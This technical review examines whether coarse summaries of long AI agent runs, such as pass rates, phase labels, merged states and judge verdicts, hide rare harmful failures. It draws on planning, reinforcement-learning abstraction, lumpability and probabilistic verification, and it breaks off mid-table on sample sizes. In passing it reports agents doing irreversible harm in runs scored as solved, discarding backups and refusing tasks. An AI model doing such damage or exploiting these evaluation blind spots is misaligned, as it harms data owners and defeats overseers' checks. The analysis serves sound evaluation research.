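# Evaluating long AI agent runs through coarse summaries, and whether rare failures are missed

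## Long agent runs and the ways evaluators shorten them

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. After receiving a task, it writes some reasoning, issues a command, reads the output, and repeats these steps until it finishes or reaches a limit. Companies, universities and government institutes test agents on tasks such as repairing a bug or booking a flight, to learn what agents can do and what they do wrong along the way. The runs have become so long that evaluators mostly look at a score, a list of phases or a summary instead. The open problem is whether rare harmful events still show up in these shorter versions.

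### What a run contains, and why nobody reads them all

A trajectory, or run, is the full record of one attempt at a task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) write it as an ordered sequence $\tau = (s_1, \ldots, s_T)$. Each step $s_t$ holds one thought, one action and the observation that follows. For example, the agent reasons that a date format is breaking the tests, edits a file, and gets the test output back. The record also includes the task instruction and usually some metadata, such as timestamps, error codes and counts of tokens (words or pieces of words). Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, a group led from Princeton, point out that the leading AI companies now release summaries of an agent's reasoning instead of the raw text, so even the "full" run an outside evaluator sees may contain shortened reasoning.

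Step counts understate how much there is to read in an agent run, because a single step can return pages of output. Rahman and colleagues report averages of 28 steps for software repair and 33 for work in a computer terminal, with a maximum of 200, and the harder software tasks in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) average 119.7. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times and published 2.5 billion tokens of logs, about 115,000 tokens a run. Some of that is probably repetition, because an agent's software often sends the earlier conversation again with every call to the model. Even if nine tenths of it is, one person reading 250 words a minute full-time would need about six years to read the rest. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyses a far longer run, which generated almost 13 million tokens.

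Volume is only part of the difficulty. Pilditch and colleagues note that a reviewer also needs subject expertise, which is scarce, and has to connect events far apart in the transcript. Even for the *TRAJDEBUG* dataset, which has only 486 runs, three language models marked the likely failure points before the human annotators began.

The usual advice is to sample transcripts. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) call reading every transcript of a large dataset impractical. They suggest reading some in full and others only at the start and end, and oversampling rare categories that matter. They also warn that rigorous evidence requires systematic statistics, not just browsing. Because statistics require categories to count, evaluators would have to group what they read into categories even if they had unlimited readers.

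### Abstractions and collapsed regions

An abstraction assigns each concrete situation, or each stretch of steps, one coarser label. Mathematically, it is a function $\phi: X \to L$ from a large set $X$ of situations or stretches to a small set $L$ of labels. Each label is an abstract state. The collapsed region of a label $\ell$ is the set of everything that receives it, $\{x \in X : \phi(x) = \ell\}$.

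The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) defines a function of this kind from "ground" states to abstract ones. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example that keeps only the y coordinate of a position. All positions at the same height become one abstract state, so the left-right position is lost. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) fits language-model agents better because its function takes the whole history so far as input, and what an agent did forty steps ago is often part of its present situation. The finest abstraction gives every history its own label, so it shortens nothing.

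A judge is a language model that reads a run, or a summary of it, and returns a verdict. If it receives the same label for two cases, it has no basis for treating them differently. If one case is harmful and the other harmless, a judge that gives one fixed verdict per label gets at least one of them wrong. A more capable judge doesn't help, because the label omits the information needed to tell the cases apart.

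In an invented example, an agent has to move a company's database to a new format. It writes a backup, migrates the data, and then runs queries against the new database to verify the result. In 1% of runs, the backup command leaves an empty file without giving an error message. The migration still succeeds in those runs, and the verification step checks only the new database, so every run gets the same labels ("backup done", "migrated", "verified") and passes. The empty backup becomes a problem only when someone needs to restore the old data.

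The numbers are made up, but the type of accident isn't far-fetched. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes a failure case in which an agent drops the backup before it has finished transferring the data, leaving no way to recover.

### Three things to group: situations, steps and runs

Evaluators can merge situations into states. *ProbGuard* (2025), a system that monitors agents while they work, does this with yes/no questions and treats situations with the same answers as one state. For the database agent, the questions might be whether a backup file exists, whether the new database exists and whether verification has passed. Three questions give at most eight states, however many different situations occur. An empty backup file still counts as a yes to the first question, so it can put a run in the same state as a complete backup would. A fourth question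 about the file's size would separate the two cases, but only if someone thinks to include it.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses a still simpler rule, which merges all situations where the agent's last activity was the same. The agents studied have between 6 and 42 kinds of activity, and each model has one more state than its agent has kinds of activity. So an agent that has just edited a file is in the same state whether the edit was its first or its fiftieth, and whether or not it was sensible.

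Evaluators can also merge steps within a run into phases or macro-actions. Pilditch and colleagues had a language model give each of 580 agent outputs one principal label, such as "Benchmark construction" or "Manuscript write-up", and then merged neighbouring outputs with the same label into 129 phases, averaging about four and a half outputs each. Human annotators similarly grouped the 20,866 operations in the 405 coding runs that *AgentPProf* (2026) uses into 2,948 stages, averaging about seven operations each.

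A macro-action is several low-level steps shown or planned as one action. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, say that macro-actions arise in practice from composed tools and workflows. The database agent might call a single tool named "prepare migration" that checks the disk, writes the backup and closes open connections, and the log might show one line with the result "ok". They also discuss two related cases, a sub-agent that does part of the work out of sight and returns only a result, and a long history that the system compacts to save space. In all of these it matters a great deal whether anyone kept the provenance, meaning the original steps behind the short version, because a reviewer can then check the steps behind the "ok".

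The remaining option is to merge whole runs into clusters of similar runs or into an average. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, mostly reports average pass rates. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes one version, pass@k, which is the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in k attempts. With k = 10, a task that the agent solved once and failed nine times counts as much as a task it solved ten times. That's reasonable for measuring what the agent can do at its best, but pass@k is close to useless for measuring how often it does damage, because it discards the failed attempts.

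These groupings stack. An average pass rate first turns each run into pass or fail and then merges the runs.

Pass/fail is the coarsest summary that still carries information, because it gives every run one of two labels. Rahman and colleagues call the score "a single bit", and they found solved runs in which the agent had done irreversible harm. Failed runs are just as mixed. In the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, which covers 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, one agent refused in 10% of its attempts. A pass rate groups those refusals with attempts in which the agent tried and couldn't do the task, although the two mean quite different things for anyone estimating danger.

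Pass/fail results do have advantages. A program can often compute them, they mean the same thing for every run, and they make thousands of runs comparable. Phase labels from a language model don't automatically have any of these properties.

### Two senses of "rare"

People use "rare failure" to mean two different things. A failure can be rare across runs, like the empty backup, which occurs in one run out of a hundred. It can also be rare within a run, taking up very few of its steps. The wrong command in a 120-step run is under 1% of the steps, even if every run contains one.

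*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) starts from 2,790 annotated runs of agents that search for and synthesise information. In 1,890 of them (67.7%), annotators could tie at least one error to a particular span of the run. Errors are therefore common across these runs, but a reader still has to find the right span within a run.

Length connects the two senses. Wang and colleagues stress that a small error rate per step compounds over a long task. If each step went wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others, then $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of 100-step runs would contain at least one wrong step. (Independence is a poor assumption for agents, as the figures below suggest, but the direction is right.)

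Merging runs mainly hides failures that occur in few runs. Even if the scorer caught every empty backup and failed those runs, the average pass rate would fall by only one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. Merging steps into phases is most likely to hide failures confined to a single step, because a phase label describes what the agent was doing for most of the phase. If an agent deletes the wrong directory halfway through building a benchmark, the phase would still be labeled "building a benchmark".

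Merging situations into states can hide both common and rare failures. If no label depends on the size of the backup file, an empty backup would go undetected whether it occurred 50% of the time or 1%. Rarity only makes it less likely that somebody opens a raw run and notices. Averaging can also dilute a failure. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, an abstract state's behaviour is a weighted average over the concrete states inside it, so if the weights follow frequency, empty backups that occur 1% of the time contribute only 1% of that average.

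Automatic clustering can dilute rare failures more crudely. *Divergent Paths* (2026) pools the steps from at most 50 runs of a task and clusters them by similarity, with at least five steps per cluster. Steps that fit no cluster go into a single outlier state. A kind of step that occurs fewer than five times in the pool therefore can't get its own state. It ends up either in a larger cluster of similar steps or among outliers that are unusual for unrelated reasons. If 1% of runs produced an empty backup, 50 runs would contain an average of 0.5 empty backups.

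### The database agent as a Markov chain

Once runs are sequences of labels, an analyst can use them to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. The analyst estimates these probabilities by counting how often each label follows each other label and dividing by the totals. *ATLAS* (2026) builds its chains over labels that a language model assigned, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) over clusters of steps with names such as "plan" and "tool result". For the database agent, "backup done" leads to "migrated" with probability 1, and "migrated" leads to "verified" with probability 1. Suppose instead that the migration fails in 5% of runs, whatever the state of the backup, and that every failure forces the agent to restore the old data. The chain then goes from "backup done" to "migration failed" with probability 0.05, and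 from there to "restored" with probability 0.99 and to "data lost" with probability 0.01. Multiplying along the path gives $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$, or one lost database in 2,000 runs. That average is correct, but the 1% figure is wrong for any particular run whose migration has just failed, because the true chance of losing the data is either zero or one, depending on a file that the label doesn't describe.

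Data from real agents give a less artificial chain with two states, "correct step" and "wrong step". In the software runs of Rahman and colleagues, the next step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures are 5.3% and 58.1%. If these numbers described a true Markov chain, a streak of wrong steps would last on average $1/(1-0.404)$, or about 1.7 steps, in software and about 2.4 in computer use. Such streaks are short compared with runs of around 30 steps. But a streak can end without the agent repairing anything, because the annotators judged each step on what the agent knew at that point. An agent can act sensibly for the rest of the run without undoing the damage it has already done.

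### When a judgment on labels agrees with one on the full run

Sheshanarayana and Goli give the question a form that an experiment can test. Let $T$ be a run, $Y$ the true verdict on it, $O(T)$ the version that the judge gets to see, and $V$ the judge. A correct judgment survives the shortening when

$$V(O_{\text{full}}(T)) = Y \quad \text{implies} \quad V(O_{\text{short}}(T)) = Y.$$

The judgment does not survive if the judge returns a wrong verdict on the short version or no usable verdict at all, and they analyse those two outcomes separately. The definition covers only runs that the judge got right from the full version, so it excludes cases where a judge gets lost in a very long transcript and does better with a summary. Such cases seem a real possibility, and a fair comparison of short and full versions would have to count them too.

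The definition of an abstraction implies that if every run in a collapsed region deserves the same verdict, a judge can in principle reach that verdict from the label alone. Whether this condition holds depends on the question as well as the grouping. If the question is whether all the data arrived in the new database, every run labelled "backup done, migrated, verified" deserves a yes, so the judge doesn't need the full record. If the question is whether the company could get its old data back, runs with that label deserve different verdicts because some have an empty backup. A judge that sees only the labels and always answers yes matches the verdict from the full record in 99% of runs, and all of its errors are on runs with an empty backup.

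## What theory says a coarse description preserves

Planning researchers and software engineers used coarse descriptions long before language-model agents existed, and they worked out when a conclusion drawn from such a description also holds for the full system. The conditions depend on the conclusion. For example, a grouping can preserve every good decision and still give a saved database and a lost one the same label.

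### Plans that leave out the details

In hierarchical planning, a planner settles the main steps first and fills in the details afterwards. Erol, Hendler and Nau formalized one form of this, hierarchical task networks, in the 1990s. The planner starts with a task, such as "move the database", and a library of methods. Each method replaces a task with smaller tasks and rules about their order. "Move the database" becomes "back up, migrate, verify", and "back up" becomes "check the disk, write the file, check its size". The planner stops when only directly executable actions remain.

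A list of phases from an agent run looks like the upper level of such a network. The planner's library contains every permitted way to carry out "back up", but nobody has such a list for a phase that a language model labelled after the run.

Another style of hierarchy, named after the planner ABSTRIPS, leaves out some of the conditions for actions. Suppose the migration may start only if a backup file exists and is complete. If the abstract version drops the completeness requirement, "write an empty file, migrate" becomes a valid abstract plan. The planner has to repair this plan at the detailed level by inserting steps, and sometimes no repair exists.

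In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) studied when planners can avoid that trouble. A hierarchy has this property if, for every problem that has a detailed solution, the planner can fill in any abstract solution without going back to choose another. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* shows that, under certain assumptions, a hierarchy can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

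The property is also "not often met in practice," according to Bacchus and Yang's longer report, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. They replace it with a probability $p$ that the planner can carry a solution down one level. If $p$ is 0.9 and the hierarchy requires four such refinements, a planner that never backtracks succeeds with probability $0.9^4$, or about 66%, assuming the levels are independent. In experiments with two planners, abstraction sped up the search only in hierarchies where most abstract solutions could be refined, and it sometimes slowed the search in others.

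Even if a hierarchy has the property, an evaluator can't tell from the coarse plan whether a particular run succeeded, because the property only guarantees that some way of filling in the plan works. For example, "back up, migrate, verify" has a detailed version that works, but a run that made an empty backup followed a different detailed version of the same plan.

The reverse direction is more useful for finding failures. Bacchus and Yang also describe an upward solution property: if a detailed solution exists, then a chain of abstract solutions leads down to it. They credit Tenenberg with the proof that every ABSTRIPS-style hierarchy has it. It follows that if no abstract plan reaches a goal, no detailed plan does either. Now let the "goal" be an accident, such as losing the data. If no abstract plan loses the data even after the planner has dropped some conditions, then no detailed plan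 does. (Finding an abstract plan that loses the data settles nothing, because one of the dropped conditions might have blocked it.)

### What a macro-action keeps

Reinforcement learning's version of the macro-action is the "option", which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. An option consists of a set of situations where it may start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. The tool "prepare migration" fits this description because it can start once the database is reachable, runs its inner commands, and stops when the backup command returns.

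To plan with an option $o$ from situation $s$, an agent needs two quantities:

$$r(s,o) = E\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k\right], \qquad p(s' \mid s,o) = \sum_{k} \gamma^k \, P(o \text{ stops in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps}).$$

The first is the expected reward collected while the option runs, and the second describes the state in which the option ends. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With these two quantities for every option, the agent can compute the exact value of a plan made of options without examining the individual steps within them.

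That guarantee holds, but events in the middle of an option affect the calculation only through the reward and the final situation. For example, "prepare migration" might make the customer table public for two seconds and then private again. If the reward doesn't penalise this, the option has the same $r$ and $p$ as a version that never exposes the table. If the final situation is described only as "backup done", complete and empty backups count as the same outcome.

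Options summarise a macro-action by averages. *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions* (Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, 2007) instead describes a high-level action by its reachable set $R$, which contains every state that some way of carrying out the action leads to. The paper calls this "angelic" because the planner will later choose how to carry out the action, so it can count on a choice that suits its goal.

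Computing the exact reachable set $R$ often takes too much computation, so the planner uses two approximations, $L \subseteq R \subseteq U$. The lower set $L$ contains only reachable states but may miss some, while the upper set $U$ contains all of them and may include extras. For a plan of several actions, the planner feeds the sets that one action produces into the next. If the final $L$ contains a goal state, some detailed version of the plan is certain to work, and the planner can commit to the plan. If the final $U$ contains no goal state, no detailed version can work. If only $U$ contains a goal state, the planner has to examine finer steps.

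An evaluator can use the same sets, but the run is over, so the evaluator can't choose a favourable way to carry out the step and must allow for the possibility that the agent carried it out badly. If $U$ contains no harmful state, every run with that label is harmless. If $L$ contains one, at least one way of carrying out the step does harm. Otherwise the label establishes neither. For "prepare migration: ok", $U$ contains both a complete and an empty backup, so the label doesn't establish that the run was harmless. If the tool checked the file before returning "ok", $U$ would no longer contain the empty backup. Angelic planning treats the result of each detailed action as known, so somebody has to add a silent disk error to the description by hand.

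### When merged states still form a Markov chain

Grouping situations raises a different problem, because a run passes through many of them and errors can build up. Kemeny and Snell found the exact condition under which a merged Markov chain is still a Markov chain, and Tian and Kannan (2006), in *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes*, restate it. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability of moving from concrete state $i$ to concrete state $k$, and let $E_1, \ldots, E_v$ be the groups. The chain is "lumpable" if and only if, for every pair of groups $E_\alpha$ and $E_\beta$,

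$$\sum_{k \in E_\beta} p_{ik} = \sum_{k \in E_\beta} p_{jk} \quad \text{for all } i, j \in E_\alpha.$$

Two states may be grouped under one label only if they have the same total probability of moving to each group next, though they can differ in which concrete states they move to. These totals are the transition probabilities of the merged chain, whatever mix of concrete states the runs started from. Bisimulation extends the idea to systems with actions and rewards. Two states are bisimilar if each action gives the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group.

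The database agent breaks the condition at "migration failed", where the chance of moving to "data lost" is 0 with a complete backup and 1 with an empty one. The accident begins one step earlier, at "backup done", but the condition holds there because complete and empty backups have the same 5% chance of moving to "migration failed".

To fix this, an analyst has to use labels that separate complete backups from empty ones from the moment the agent wrote the file. If the analyst splits only "migration failed" by kind of backup, "backup done" violates the condition, because the chance of moving from there to "failed with an empty backup" is 0% for a complete backup and 5% for an empty one. The merged "backup done" label would still give every run the same 0.05% risk.

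When the condition fails, earlier labels can generally help predict the next one even when the current label is known, and the merged chain ignores them. The condition is also hard to check. *An Eigenvector Condition for Markov Chain Lumpability* calls the existing conditions "difficult to verify in practice", especially for large chains. This difficulty arises even when the full table of probabilities is known. An analyst who fits a chain to agent traces has only estimates, which would almost never agree exactly even if the true probabilities did.

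### Groupings that preserve good decisions

In reinforcement learning, the usual requirement is that an agent that sees only the labels can still act well, which is weaker than requiring a correct chain. The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, transition probabilities that depend on the action, and a reward for each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on.

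Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted exact groupings of states into five classes, from finest to coarsest, by what the states in a group must share. In the first, they share the same rewards and the same transition probabilities to each group, as in bisimulation. In the second, each action has the same value in every state of the group under any given policy. In the third, only the optimal value of each action must be the same. In the fourth, the states share a best action and its value, and in the fifth, they share only a best action.

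The coarsest class groups situations by best action, which can be enough for a good decision but not for a correct verdict. After a failed migration, the best action is to restore the backup, whether or not the backup is empty, because trying does no harm. Both situations may therefore get the same label. An agent that sees only this label still does the right thing, but an evaluator can't tell from it whether the data survived. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) describes state abstraction as ignoring irrelevant information, and here information is irrelevant if it doesn't change the best action.

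How much an exact grouping shrinks a problem depends on how many states share the same optimal values. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, by Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, includes a grid of 10 rows and 4 columns in which the agent earns reward by reaching the top. All positions in a row have the same optimal values, so the 40 states can be merged into 10 without loss. But in a randomly generated problem with 100 states, no two states had identical values, so exact grouping merged none of them.

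Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman therefore allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Two states may share a label if their optimal values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that an agent using the best policy for the merged problem loses at most

$$V^*(s) - V^{\text{merged}}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

from any starting state $s$, where $V^*$ is the value of acting optimally and $V^{\text{merged}}$ the value of following the merged policy.

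In the proof, averaging over a group shifts values by up to $\varepsilon$ at each time step, which adds up to at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ over the discounted future. An agent may then overrate a bad action and underrate the best one, each by up to that amount, so a wrong choice loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in value. The agent might make such a choice at every step, so the total loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

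The bound weakens quickly as tasks get longer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible value is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, and even a strict tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ allows a loss of up to $2 \times 0.001 / 0.0001 = 20$. A policy that earns the maximum in 99% of runs and nothing in the other 1% loses only 1 on average, well within the bound. The bound falls below 1 only if the tolerance is under 0.00005. At a tolerance of 0.005, the bound equals the highest possible value, so it excludes no policy.

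The bound holds from every state, and the tolerance applies to every pair of states in a group, however rare they are. If losing the data forfeits all future reward, an empty backup lowers the value of "migrate" by about 5 (a 5% chance of losing 100), which is thousands of times the tolerance. A grouping that respects the tolerance would therefore have to separate the two kinds of backup. But someone has to know the value of migrating with an empty backup, which means already knowing that empty backups happen. The reward also has to depend on whether the data survives. If it depends only on whether the migration succeeded, both backups have the same value and the theorem allows them to be merged with no loss.

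Rewards and transition probabilities are closer to what an evaluator could estimate from runs. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman give a bound on the loss from grouping states that are similar in both, but it grows with the number of concrete states. With 1,000 states and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, the bound allows a loss of about 2 million on a scale of 100.

Their experiments suggest that the formula is often pessimistic, but also that performance can collapse suddenly. In Taxi, a small grid where an agent has to deliver passengers, merging did not hurt performance up to a tolerance of roughly 0.02 to 0.025, but beyond that it fell sharply. They attribute the drop to the agent getting reward only when it reaches the goal, so it gets none once a merge removes information it needs to get there. In the random problem, which has many nearly optimal policies, performance declined smoothly.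 Most agent benchmarks are closer to Taxi, since a run either passes or fails. A grouping that works well at one level of coarseness may therefore be useless at the next.

### One average rate for two kinds of run

The database example also shows what happens when an analyst merges two kinds of run and fits one probability to both. In a modified version, the agent keeps working on an unreliable server after the backup. In the 1% of runs with an empty backup, each step has a 10% chance of permanently losing the data. In the other 99%, the backup is complete, so permanent loss is impossible.

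The analyst watches runs of 100 steps. A run with an empty backup survives 100 steps with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, so practically all of these runs lose their data and the overall loss rate is 1%. If no label describes the state of the backup, the natural model has one constant risk per step, $q$, chosen to match:

$$1 - (1-q)^{100} = 0.01, \quad \text{so} \quad q \approx 0.01\%.$$

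The true share of runs that have lost their data by step $n$ is $0.01 \times (1 - 0.9^n)$. The two formulas agree at 100 steps, where the analyst fitted the model, but at almost no other length.

| Steps | True share of runs with lost data | Prediction from one pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.65% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.6% |

The pooled model underestimates the risk of data loss in short runs and overestimates it in long ones. The vulnerable runs lose their data early, after ten steps on average, and the remaining runs are safe however long they last. The pooled model spreads the same losses evenly over time and keeps predicting new ones after the vulnerable runs have lost their data.

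The error also affects decisions during a run. After 50 steps without a loss, the chance that a run has an empty backup drops from 1% to about 0.005%, because most runs with an empty backup would have failed by then. The true risk at the next step is therefore about 0.0005%. The pooled model gives 0.01% at every step, which is roughly twenty times too high here and ten times too low at the first step. More data wouldn't help, because even a million runs of 100 steps would give a precise estimate of $q$ but the same wrong predictions at 10 and 1,000 steps.

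### Allowing for everything that could happen

Software verification avoids this kind of error by using over-approximation instead of averaging. An over-approximation treats a label as allowing everything that can happen in any situation it covers. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, call an abstraction "conservative" if every property that holds in the abstract model also holds in the concrete one. So if a conservative abstraction has no path to lost data, the real system has none either.

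Abstract interpretation does this by running a program on simplified values. Instead of a backup file's exact size, the analysis might keep a range, such as 0 to 5 gigabytes. The range includes 0, so the analysis can't rule out an empty file. If the program checks the file and stops when it is empty, the analysis removes 0 from the range for all the code after that check.

Predicate abstraction groups states by their answers to yes/no questions, as ProbGuard does. The analysis then draws an arrow from one group to another if at least one state in the first can move to at least one state in the second. Every real run therefore corresponds to a path along the arrows. If a disk error can lead to lost data, the analysis draws an arrow for it whether the error occurs in one run in a million or in every second run.

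The drawback is false alarms, because a path along the arrows can join moves that no single run could make. Suppose the agent's software stops the run whenever the backup file is empty, so no run with an empty backup reaches the migration. Suppose also that the questions cover only whether a backup exists and whether the migration failed. The label "backup exists, migration failed" then includes a state with an empty backup file, and that state gives the label an arrow to "data lost". The analysis therefore raises an alarm about an accident that can't happen. Adding a question about the file's contents would remove the false alarm, and counterexample-guided refinement automates the search for such questions.

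Over-approximation also catches only the kinds of failure that someone has specified. For example, an analysis that checks for lost data raises no alarm if the agent copies the customer table to a public server. The basic method doesn't include probabilities, so a reviewer can't tell a one-in-a-million accident from a common one, and a large system might produce far more alarms than anyone could check.

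### Bounds on how likely a failure is

Kwiatkowska and colleagues reintroduced probabilities without going back to averages. Their method turns the merged system into a game. Whenever the system enters a group, player 1 picks one of the concrete states inside it. This choice represents the information lost in grouping. Player 2 then makes any choice that was open in the original system, such as how long a message takes to arrive, and chance decides the next group.

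Suppose the question is how likely a failure can become in the worst case, $p^{\max}$. Player 2 tries to bring the failure about. If player 1 tries to prevent it, the game gives a lower bound, and if player 1 helps, it gives an upper bound:

$$\sup_{\sigma_2} \inf_{\sigma_1} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2} \;\le\; p^{\max} \;\le\; \sup_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2} p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}.$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the players' strategies, and $p^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}$ is the probability of the failure when the players follow these strategies. A similar pair of bounds holds for the best case, $p^{\min}$.

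Having two players separates two kinds of uncertainty. In a small worked example, the true minimum and maximum probabilities of reaching a target are 0.789 and 0.947. The game bounds the minimum between 0.7 and 0.889 and the maximum between 0.889 and 1. Without separate players, the same grouping bounds both probabilities only between 0.7 and 1. The gap between the lower and upper bounds also measures how much the grouping has lost, which an average can't measure.

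For the agent on the unreliable server, the system has no open choices, so only player 1 makes choices. The probability of losing the data by step 10 is 0 if player 1 always picks "complete backup" and about 65% if it always picks "empty backup". The interval from 0 to 65% is correct for every run, unlike the pooled 0.1%, but it is too wide to be very useful except as a sign that the label mixes very different cases. Splitting the label would give exact values of 0 and 65%.

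Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the method on Zeroconf, a protocol in which a device joining a local network picks a random address and checks with the other devices that it is free. Their largest model, with 64 addresses and 8 existing devices, has 838,905 states, and the merged version has 881. For a network with 32 addresses and 8 devices, the true probability that the new device ends up with a free address is 0.99996896, and the method bounds it between 0.99985420 and 0.99999949.

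They describe approximations like these as tight, which is true for the probability of success. The same bounds look much looser when restated as the probability of failure. The true failure rate is about 1 in 32,000, and the bounds run from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 6,900, a factor of nearly 300. Still, the upper bound proves that the failure is rarer than 1 in 6,800, and a similar guarantee would be very useful to someone evaluating an agent.

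If the bounds are too far apart, the analyst can split some groups and repeat the calculation. Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010) developed this loop into a full method in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*. In the original version, the user supplied the grouping and the software built the full model before shrinking it. *Game-Based Probabilistic Predicate Abstraction with PRISM*, by the same group, combines the game with predicate abstraction to avoid the limits of tools that work on the model itself.

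### Why language-model agents rarely supply the model

These guarantees require a description of the full system: its states and what can follow each one. Engineers can write one for Zeroconf because the protocol specifies what a device does next, and they can make reasonable assumptions about lost messages. For a language-model agent, the state includes the whole conversation so far and the condition of every file and server the agent can reach. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and agent runs are often a hundred times longer. The developer can compute the probability of the model's next token, but nobody has a full description of how a website or a failing disk will respond to the agent.

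The main obstacle to applying the value-loss bound is that it requires the optimal values, which nobody can calculate for an agent with a shell and an internet connection. The dependence on history is a smaller obstacle, since Hutter proved the same bound for groupings beyond the MDP setting, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman note.

Recorded runs can't replace the model either. Counting transitions between labels gives only averages, whereas an over-approximation must include every transition that could occur. A transition that never occurred in 50 runs may be impossible or merely rare. If the analyst leaves out all such transitions, the result is no longer an over-approximation and can miss failures. Including every conceivable transition instead makes every accident reachable from everywhere, so the alarms can't distinguish dangerous states from safe ones. In angelic planning terms, recorded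 runs can fill in the lower set $L$, because whatever happened was possible, but no number of clean runs establishes the upper set $U$.

The theorems assume that a fixed rule assigns each situation to one group. When a language model labels the run instead, it may put the same stretch in a different group on a second reading, and then the groups have no definite boundaries.

A proof is more realistic for the software around the model. An engineer can treat the language model as game-based abstraction treats an opponent, assuming it may issue any command at any time, and analyse only the tools that carry out the commands. If the migration tool first compares the backup with the original data and stops if they differ, nothing the model writes can make that tool migrate the data without a complete backup. The proof must describe a few hundred lines of ordinary code, but not the language model.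 It covers only the tool, though, and an agent with an unrestricted shell could migrate the database without calling it.

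## How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

Without a full description of the system, an evaluator has to rely on recorded runs. Suppose 300 runs of the database agent produce no flagged failure. Either no failure occurred in those runs, or one occurred and the labels or the judge obscured it. Medical researchers face the same ambiguity when a drug trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Adding agent runs increases the number of cases observed, but not how thoroughly each one is checked for failures.

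### What a clean record rules out

Let $p$ be the chance that a run contains the failure. If the runs are independent and the evaluator would notice every failure, the chance that $n$ runs contain none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

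The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact version for small trials of new treatments, where the uncertainty is largest.

For 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, which is only just low enough to rule out an empty backup in 1% of runs. It is far too high to rule out the database agent's rarer accident, the loss of all data in one run out of 2,000. There is an 86% chance that 300 runs contain no such loss.

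The bound is weaker for situations that few runs reach. Suppose the agent works on a nearly full disk in 10% of the 300 runs. Only those 30 runs give evidence about nearly full disks, so the bound for them is $3/30$, or about 10%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists apply the rule to subgroups in the same way, for example by age and gender. The 1% bound is correct as an average over all 300 runs, but the 10% bound applies to a customer whose disks are always nearly full. To lower that bound to 1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 runs in total, or a way to start more of them with a nearly full disk. If no label records the free disk space, the evaluator can't count the 30 runs and has only the 1% average bound.

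Independence is a strong assumption too. Agent benchmarks often repeat each task, so 300 runs may be ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. If the failure depends entirely on the task, the extra attempts add no information and the bound is again 10%. The tasks also have to resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for chat models by simulating deployment and comparing the estimated rates of misbehaviour with those in production. The estimates were informative, and better than those from adversarially selected production data.

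### Sample sizes for a judge that misses cases

An evaluator planning a test can turn the calculation around and ask how many runs give a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. If the failure occurs with probability $p$ and the judge catches a share $d$ of the cases, each run produces a correct flag with probability $pd$. The evaluator therefore needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - pd)} \approx \frac{3}{pd}.$$

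| Failure occurs in | Runs needed if the judge catches every case | Runs needed if it catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 299 | 998 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,985 |
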